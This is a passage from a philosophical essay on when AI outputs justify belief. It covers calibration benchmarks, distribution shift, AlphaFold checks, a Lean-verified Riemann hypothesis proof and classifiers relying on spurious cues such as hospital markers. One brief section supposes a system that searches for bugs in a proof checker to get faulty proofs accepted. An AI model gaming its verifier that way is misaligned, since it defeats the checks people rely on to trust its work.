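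The fourth step is the most contested. One objection is that "believing the program about white men's faces" is a process type of its own. Buijsman replies that most theories identify the type by what happens in the believer's mind, and a user who accepts every output does the same thing each time. One theory does allow finer types, because it divides a process wherever a factor makes a statistical difference to its success, but this division has no natural end. For example, adding two positive whole numbers to find their product gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, so "adding to solve 2 × 2" would become a type of its own, with a perfect record. Every true belief would then come from a perfectly reliable type and every false one from a perfectly unreliable type.

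Buijsman recognises that narrow ranges face the same danger. If the range can shrink to fit the successes, a lucky guess will look reliable. In an example from the philosophers David Henderson and Terence Horgan, Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. Her method works where she is, but only by accident, because all the yellow buildings in that district happen to be barns. A range that is too wide can make a reliable method look unreliable. Young birds recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak, which works in the nest, and it would be odd to call their method unreliable because it fails on cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory.

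Buijsman's solution limits which cases count in two ways. It includes only cases with similar content, meaning those where the system gives a similar output or where such an output would have been correct. Among these, it includes only cases whose inputs are similar to the actual input, allowing for plausible changes. The success must also be non-accidental, for instance because training produced it, although Buijsman leaves a full account of this to later work.

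For a positive result from the invented test, the content rule selects the 1,080 people who tested positive and the 10 whom the test missed. The test was right about 90 of these 1,090 people, or 8.3%, which is a sensible figure. But suppose another test never gives a false positive and misses half of the people with the condition. Its success rate over Buijsman's range is only 50%, which is strange because all of its positive results are correct. Missed cases are a reason to doubt negative results and should not count against positive ones. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) are closer to the truth in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, where they say that false positives and false negatives need separate limits.

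The rule about similar inputs is harder to assess because it depends on how similarity is measured. A classifier can give different labels to two photographs that differ by a single pixel, and two pictures of the same dog can have almost no pixels in common. Buijsman admits that the range of similar inputs must be "reasonably large, but not too large", which does not yet settle where it ends. The rule still improves on picking types case by case, since nobody may choose the range by looking at where the system succeeds.

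### When the cases change after testing

Developers usually measure a success rate on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what such a figure guarantees. Suppose the developers draw N test cases at random from some source. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured success rate will differ from the system's true accuracy on that source by t or more is at most

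2e^(−2Nt²).

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the measured reliability is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. This holds only if the developers did not use the test cases to choose the system. If they tried fifty versions and kept the one with the best test score, that score probably overstates the system's reliability.

The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source. On cases from elsewhere, a system's positive results can be much less reliable even if its overall accuracy stays the same. If developers measure the invented test at the specialist clinic, it is right 90% of the time, and 90% of its positive results are correct. If a government then uses the same test to screen the whole population, it is still right 90% of the time, but only 8.3% of its positive results are correct, because a different group of people is taking it.

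Grote and colleagues describe several ways the cases can change. Some changes come from outside, as when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated and many early symptoms lost their predictive value. Others come from using the system. A forecast of many infections may lead a government to impose a lockdown that makes the forecast wrong. A system may also have relied on accidental cues that are missing elsewhere, or someone may alter inputs to fool it. There is no general method for predicting such changes. Researchers combine knowledge of the field with tests on outside data and repeated retraining, which Grote and colleagues describe as trial and error.

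Measured reliability also depends on the period chosen. Buijsman gives the example of programs that learned before the pandemic to flag sudden purchases of garden equipment as possible fraud. When people under lockdown took up gardening, the programs' long and excellent record was no longer a good guide to whether the next flag was correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem and notes that reliabilists have given it little attention. For someone deciding whether to believe a flag today, the rate of correct flags under today's conditions seems to matter most. The old record is evidence about that rate, but it becomes weaker evidence as conditions change.

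Reliability is harder to measure for language models. Grote and colleagues ask how to test a model on unseen data if its developers trained it on virtually the whole internet, and how to estimate its performance precisely if its uses have no clear limits. If a model answers questions about cookery, tax and topology, its overall success rate would not be much use to someone asking about tax.

### Confidence in a single output

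A system can also state how likely each output is to be correct. The statements are calibrated over a set of cases if, among the outputs with confidence c, the share that are correct is c:

Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c.

If a system is well calibrated, 70% of the outputs it gives with 70% confidence should be right. To measure how far a system falls short of this, researchers often sort its outputs into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by the number of outputs in it. This average is called the expected calibration error.

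In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on research mathematics. They told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then to give a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model resolved nine of them with computer-checked proofs.

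| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

On average the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of success, but it succeeded 10.3% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.513. The estimates were still informative, because about 71% of the time a conjecture the model resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't. The design makes some overconfidence likely, since the problems that look easiest to the model will tend to include those whose difficulty it has underestimated, but this can hardly account for a gap of fifty points.

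Models do much better on some other questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

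The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Lower scores are better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said "25%" would expect to score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The scores depend on knowledge as well as calibration. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated, but the best models score better because they also know many of the answers.

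Asking a model how confident it is may be a poor way to estimate its accuracy, even when the model contains the information needed for a good estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that they could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from models' internal states, but that the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. When they adjusted the stated confidence to match the internal estimate, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

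Reliability also depends on how the user interprets the output. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this to mean there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the user and the system together. On this view, the same label can give one person a justified belief and another an unjustified one.

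### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when an input is unfamiliar, so that not every case has to be graded. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019) made an early proposal of this kind in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. They objected that high average accuracy is not enough to show whether a single output is reliable, and built classifiers that check each output against the training cases. For each new input, the classifier finds the training cases within a fixed distance of it, in both an early and a later layer of the network. If all these neighbours have the network's chosen label, the classifier reports "I know". If some of them have other labels, it reports "I may know". If it finds no neighbours in one of the layers, or none with the chosen label, it reports "I don't know".

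On ordinary images of handwritten digits, one version of Virani and colleagues' method reported "I know" for 59% of the images. It was right about 99.7% of those and 90.7% of the rest. The researchers also tested images altered to fool the network. A simpler method, which accepted the network's answer whenever the network's confidence was high, accepted 85% of the altered digits and was right about fewer than 3% of them. The new method reported "I know" for none of them, but it still did so for 14% of altered pictures of traffic signs and was nearly always wrong about those.

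The method turns the generality problem into a choice of distance. If the distance is tiny, no input has neighbours and the classifier never reports "I know". If it is huge, every input has neighbours of every kind and the classifier always reports "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that produced the most reports of "I know" on a separate set of data. This rule is practical, but it gives no reason to think those neighbours are the right ones to consult. They considered the mismatch between mathematical distance and similarity of meaning their most serious difficulty.

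Language models can also decline to answer, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that more training in reasoning sometimes made models worse at abstaining on AbstentionBench, a 2025 set of unanswerable questions.

### The choice of calibration set

Calibration leaves the generality problem unsolved, because a system can be calibrated over one set of cases and not over another. Suppose the invented test prints "90% confident" on every result. Since 90% of all its results are correct, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole population, but a person with a positive result would be badly misled. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

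The makers could print "8.3%" on positive results and "99.9%" on negative ones. That would be much more useful, but 8.3% would be far too low at the specialist clinic. A language model's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and the wording of books, but slightly underconfident about the facts nobody could work out.

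Requiring calibration within every group to which a case belongs would be useless, because some groups contain only that case. In a group of one, the only calibrated confidence is 100% if the output is correct and 0% if it is incorrect. The finest process types were useless for the same reason.

A more modest rule is to use the narrowest group that the user can recognise and for which there is enough data. A doctor who knows only that a patient tested positive in general screening should use the 8.3% figure. If she learns that the patient has the typical symptoms, she should use the clinic's figure of 90%, and the same result may then justify her in believing that the patient has the condition. The rule makes justification depend partly on the user's evidence, so it may not satisfy Conee and Feldman's demand for a purely reliabilist solution. Beddor thinks that reliabilism's best prospects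 lie in adopting parts of the rival view that justification depends on evidence, and this is a natural place to do so. The rule is harder to apply when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses, because there may be no record of how the test performs on similar people. The doctor then has to judge which of the recorded groups the patient most resembles.

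## Outputs whose correctness can be checked independently

The doctor needed a success rate because she had only the classifier's output to go on. If she orders a biopsy and the pathologist finds a tumour, she no longer has to decide which group of past patients her patient most resembles. The classifier's flag explains why she ordered the biopsy, but the pathologist's finding now justifies her belief, and would do so even if the classifier turned out to have responded to a mark in the corner of the image.

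Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrived at an idea from what supports it. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks and argues that a network's opacity is a problem chiefly when scientists treat its outputs as findings in their own right. If they use the outputs only to decide what to investigate, and then support the finding by other means, they do not need to know how the network worked.

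One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Some properties of a knot are geometric, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called its signature. A team of researchers suspected that the two kinds were connected but could not say how, so they trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, which suggested that there was a connection to find. Three of the measurements mattered most to the predictions. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke their first guess, and revised it to

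|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a constant, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets. The mathematicians proved this for every knot in a large class. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so thinking the network was useless is no reason to doubt the theorem.

Duede's other case is less clear-cut. A network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake with an AUC of 0.85. The best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede holds that the improved theory is justified in the usual way, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one. That is right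 if the researchers tested the theory against real earthquakes. If their only evidence for the three quantities had been the match with the network's forecasts, support for the theory would have depended partly on the network's reliability.

### Predicted protein structures

Scientists can use the same system in both ways. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Duede cites protein folding as a case where scientists treat a system's outputs as findings in their own right.

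Biologists can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's structure by crystallizing the protein and scattering X-rays off the crystals to map where its electrons are. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with such maps for 102 crystal structures. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably closely, but some differed from them even where AlphaFold had reported very high confidence. When a prediction matches, a biologist can base her belief in it on the map. She has to make sure the check is independent, though, because crystallographers often use a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, and a wrong starting point can bias the result.

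For most predicted structures, nobody has done the experiment. A biologist who relies on one of these has to go by AlphaFold's record and by the confidence score it gives to each part of the chain. Terwilliger (2024), in *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination*, gives these error rates:

| Confidence score (out of 100) | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error above 2 ångströms |
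|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

An error rate of 10% may be acceptable to someone choosing which protein to study next. It is more worrying for someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket in a protein, and Berkeley Lab's account of the research warns that there is no substitute for experimental data in such work.

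Duede's *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that success on test cases is never enough by itself to justify believing that a network is reliable. Two networks can do equally well on the test but very differently on new cases, and because they are opaque, scientists cannot tell in advance which one will fail. Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on such networks, but they need some further ground for doing so.

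Knowledge of biology supplies part of that ground for proteins. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote an explanation of AlphaFold's success: scientists already had an essentially complete library of the shapes that single protein domains take, so new proteins are seldom very different from the training cases. A biologist can use this explanation without knowing the network's steps, because it concerns the range of cases. Biologists also know where to be careful. Buijsman and Durán quote a warning that AlphaFold predicts a shape for a single chain of haemoglobin, although that chain would never exist in nature on its own or without its iron-containing group. A biologist can therefore be justified in believing an unconfirmed structure, but her justification depends on AlphaFold's reliability for proteins of that type, and she would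 lose it if she learned that the protein was unusual.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an output completely without trusting its source at all. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function is defined for every complex number except 1, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out.

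On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and of the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No paper accompanied it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published the result before he had mastered all of its mathematics.

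The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a proof is a long expression built from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel works out what the expression proves and compares this with the theorem's statement. If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the expression.

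The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), describes formal verification as mechanised scepticism. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts only what the argument compels. The sceptic does not need to trust the prover, just as people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check do not need to know how often Claude is right. Similarly, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about research conjectures does not make its computer-checked proofs less reliable.

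The Lean files contain the steps that support the theorem. They do not record how Claude found those steps, and they need not match an explanation published with them. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The result came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and the two do not correspond. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written argument.

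### What people still have to trust

The kernel can establish that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but use the "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The Lean statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

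That statement is false, so it has no valid proof that could mislead anyone. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone redefined the zeta function so that it always equalled 1, it would have no zeros, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate programs to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the two were identical in both comparisons. Experts in number theory had vetted the Mathlib statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on that part of the library more than a year earlier, when there was no proof to fit the statement to.

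Other results are less well supported. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

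A proof could also assume what it is supposed to prove. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms on which Alpöge's theorems depend, and they are only the three that Lean users normally assume.

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. The reliability of the checker is therefore also in question.

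The reliability of the source does not drop out entirely either. Suppose that a share p of the proofs a system submits are valid, and that the checker accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts a share e of the faulty ones. The probability that an accepted proof is valid is then

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

Suppose, hypothetically, that only one in a thousand of a system's proofs is valid. If the checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, an accepted proof has only about a 50% chance of being valid. If it wrongly accepts one in a million, the chance is 99.9%. The source therefore matters less as the checker improves. But the checker's error rate also depends on the source, since a system that looked for bugs in the checker would get more faulty proofs accepted than one that made honest mistakes. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this with Lean unless someone had asked it to.

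For the Riemann proof, the error rate of the whole procedure must be extremely low. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory, which mathematicians also assume in nearly all their other work. A faulty proof would have had to get past all of these checkers, and the shorter version would have had to get past six kernels as well.

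### A proof, or evidence that there is one

Philosophers began arguing about computer proofs because of the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all. The calculation was far too long for anyone to check by hand.

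*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2025) sets out the two main responses. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who believes the four-colour theorem relies on the hidden premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Because this premise is an empirical claim about a piece of equipment, he concluded that people know the theorem only empirically, as they know the results of an experiment.

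Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician working through a long proof can rely on her memory of having proved an earlier step without first testing that memory. Her belief in the step rests on the reasoning she remembers, not on statistics about her memory. Burge calls this an entitlement, and thinks people can have the same entitlement to rely on a computer's proof as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Duede and Davey add that Appel and Haken understood exactly what their program did at each stage, so it was carrying out their own reasoning.

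Nobody understands the steps by which a language model produces its output, so Duede and Davey hold that an output stating only that a theorem is true gives people inductive evidence at best. But if the model produces a full proof, people can run a checker whose steps they do understand, and they are entitled to rely on the checker. They can then know the theorem a priori, on the basis of reasoning alone, even if no human found the proof or could ever read it.

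The Riemann case only partly fits this account. Burge's entitlement holds only when there is no reason for doubt, and the kernel bugs of 2026 were such a reason. The Lean community responded by running several checkers and comparing the results, as a laboratory would with a suspect instrument. Burge could reply that these tests merely removed a doubt, and that the belief still rests on the proof. That may be true of people who know how Lean works. Most people who believe the theorem have never run Lean and rely on the certificate, so Tymoczko's description seems to fit them better. But the two philosophers disagree only about what kind of justification people have, and neither account needs a premise about Claude's reliability.

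Someone who cannot follow the whole proof still has excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Before the proof, computers had located trillions of zeros of the zeta function, all where Riemann expected, but infinitely many remained unexamined. A valid proof rules out every exception, so the only remaining doubt is whether something went wrong in checking it.

Friedman believes results that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself. By that standard, most mathematicians do not know many of the theorems they cite. He is right that someone who accepts a result because it was verified in Lean is relying on authority, but an authority that has checked the proof can still justify a belief. Such a person lacks only the insight that comes from working through the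 proof.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check, from intelligible proofs, which give mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. Enormously complicated logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write one without first understanding the main ideas, but AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

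A readable argument can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Here too, the source of an objection need not matter, because a mathematician can check whether the disputed step follows.

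De Toffoli and Duede, writing in September about the Navier–Stokes result, conclude that a certified answer is not yet a solution. Their argument applies with more force to a proof that came with no readable version. If "solving" a problem includes understanding the answer, they are right, but this does not weaken anyone's justification for believing the theorem. Mathematicians can also use a theorem before they understand it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis to guarantee that the test was always right. The Lean proof removes the need for that assumption, whether or not anyone can follow the proof.

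Mathematicians have started to work out why the theorem is true. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were, with this one last. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide to the argument with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

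## Causal criteria: producing an output because of a reason

Whether a system produced an output for a reason depends on what led to the output, whereas someone checking a proof in Lean can ignore what led Claude to write it. Under the causal criterion, a system produced an output for a reason if a consideration that supports the output also helped to cause it in the right way. The two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, had the same evidence, but only Miss Knowit's belief rested on it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to rest on evidence, and their theories of this basing relation would require different things of a scan classifier.

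### Theories of the basing relation

Causal theories hold that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. A classifier could satisfy the simplest version of such a theory, which would require only that signs of a tumour in a scan cause the output "tumour". Paul Moser's version also requires the believer to have been directly aware that the evidence supports the belief, even if she never put this into words. A scan classifier presumably has no such awareness.

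Counterfactual theories respond to an example of Keith Lehrer's. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that shows the same thing. He sees that the argument works, but the murders are so horrible that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. To allow for this, Marshall Swain proposed that a belief can also be based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing, because a lawyer who believes something solely because of the cards does not seem justified. Swain's theory would count a lesion as the basis of an output if the lesion would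 have produced that output had the actual cause been absent. A system could meet Swain's condition without any beliefs about its own reasons.

Doxastic theories hold that a belief rests on a reason if the believer takes the reason to be a good one. One objection is that young children seem to have reasons for their beliefs before they have any concept of evidence. Another is that a person can take a reason to be a good one without this affecting why they hold the belief. For example, Ezekiel believes everything his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It doesn't follow that all his other beliefs now rest on his belief in God. To satisfy a doxastic theory, a classifier would have to represent the shadow on the scan and also represent it as evidence of a tumour, which ordinary scan classifiers don't do.

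When a language model writes that some fact is good evidence for its answer, the sentence alone does not show that the model believes this. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) holds that whether a state counts as a belief depends on the role it plays in the agent's continuing activity. Researchers can test that role by amplifying or suppressing the state inside the model.

Keith Korcz's causal-doxastic theory allows either route. A belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it through the believer's own perceptions, beliefs and inferences, and she has not since rejected the reason. A belief also rests on a reason if she thinks the reason is a good one, provided that this higher-order belief arose from the reason and the original belief. This excludes Ezekiel, whose higher-order belief came from his leader. A classifier could qualify only by the first route. Ru Ye combines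 the two conditions, requiring that the reason cause the belief because the believer thinks the reason supports it. A system without higher-order beliefs cannot meet that requirement. It also could not satisfy the proposal in *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification*, which links basing to a person's commitments and her activity of justifying what she believes.

The only theories a scan classifier might satisfy are therefore the simple causal theory, Swain's theory and the causal half of Korcz's. But even these are theories of belief. If the classifier has no beliefs, satisfying them would show at most that its output is based on a feature of the scan much as a belief is based on a reason.

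*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. Its evidence is that models sometimes act correctly but explain their actions badly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. But a faulty explanation shows only that the output was not based on the stated reasons. It may have been based on other, possibly good, reasons that the model did not state.

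### Deviant causal chains

Every causal theory has to explain what "an appropriate way" means. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him so much that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

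Something similar can happen with chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that a classifier may learn to detect the obvious tube instead of the subtler pneumothorax. The pneumothorax would still help to cause the output "pneumothorax", because it led a doctor to insert the tube that the classifier detected, but the signs of the disease in the lung would play no part. Such a classifier might miss patients in an emergency department who still need treatment, because they don't yet have a tube.

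*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) considers a classifier that could easily learn to detect drains instead of pneumothorax, because every patient with a pneumothorax in its training data also had a drain. Under the audit instructions, a judge looks at the parts of the X-rays to which each internal feature responds most strongly, then scores the feature from 0 (core evidence of the disease) to 10 (a clearly accidental cue, such as a tube or a pacemaker).

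Kevin McCain tries to exclude deviant chains by counting only direct causes as reasons. The direct cause of the man's belief about his leg is the pain, so the belief does not rest on his having seen Sylvia. But the rule also implies that if Sally infers one claim from her evidence and a second claim from the first, the second does not rest on the evidence. The problem is worse for a network with a hundred layers, because the rule, taken strictly, would count only what the last layer receives, and no output would rest on anything in the image. The rule is useful only if one first chooses a description in which features of the image, such as tubes and lesions, can be direct causes.

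John Turri instead requires that the reason cause the belief in a way that manifests one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of inferring in a certain way. Spilling tea manifests no such trait. But training disposed the classifier to respond to tubes, so if a trained disposition counts as a cognitive trait, Turri's account implies that the output is based on the tube.

That seems the right description. It also shows that an accidental cue may be good evidence. A tube is a strong sign that a patient has had a pneumothorax, so a person could reasonably infer the pneumothorax from the tube. But the doctor can see the tube herself and wants to know about the lung.

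### Testing a causal claim by intervention

An intervention changes one thing in order to see whether something else changes as a result. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, quotes four conditions on interventions from the philosopher James Woodward. Applied to the question of whether a lesion affects a classifier's output, they are:

1. The intervention changes whether the image shows a lesion.
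2. It settles this by itself, so that nothing else influences whether the lesion is there.
3. It affects the output only through the lesion.
4. It is statistically independent of anything else that affects the output.

If an engineer paints out a lesion but leaves a smudge, the edit breaks the third condition, because the classifier may respond to the smudge. Comparing patients with and without lesions can't replace an intervention, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as which hospital they attend.

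Suppose a lung scan shows a real tumour and also a metal marker that one hospital's technicians place in the corner. A classifier gives the scan a score of 0.90. Engineers make three edited copies and get these scores, which are invented:

| | Marker present | Marker removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lesion present** | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| **Lesion removed** | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Removing the lesion lowers the score by 0.02 and removing the marker lowers it by 0.78, whether or not the other is present. If the classifier reports a tumour whenever the score is above 0.5, its output for the original scan is correct, since the patient has one, but the output is not based on the lesion. The same conclusion follows from McCain's definition, which requires a person's reasons to be enough to cause the belief when every other direct cause is gone. Without the marker, the lesion produces a score of only 0.12, which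 is below the threshold for reporting a tumour.

The engineers need all four scores. Suppose a second classifier gives 0.90 to every version except the one with neither lesion nor marker, which gets 0.10. Either feature is enough for the high score, so removing only the lesion or only the marker doesn't change it. Someone who ran only those two tests might wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered.

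Whether the second classifier's output rests on the lesion is harder to say. Perhaps both features contribute, though either would be enough alone. Or perhaps the marker, when present, switches off the part of the network that responds to lesions. On a causal theory, the output rests on the lesion only if both features contribute. On Swain's theory, it rests on the lesion in either case, because without the marker the lesion would have produced the same output. The four scores are the same in both cases, so engineers would have to examine and change the network's internal states to find out which is true. In either case, the doctor at that hospital learns nothing from the output, because any scan with the marker gets 0.90 whether or not there is a lesion.

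### Networks that relied on accidental cues

The metal marker example comes from a real study by Zech and colleagues of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but for only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

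Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, partly because of a metal token technicians had placed in the corner. This shows that the X-rays contained information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia network had used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that a model encodes from cues it relies on, and recommends testing for reliance by changing the cue while leaving the clinical content alone.

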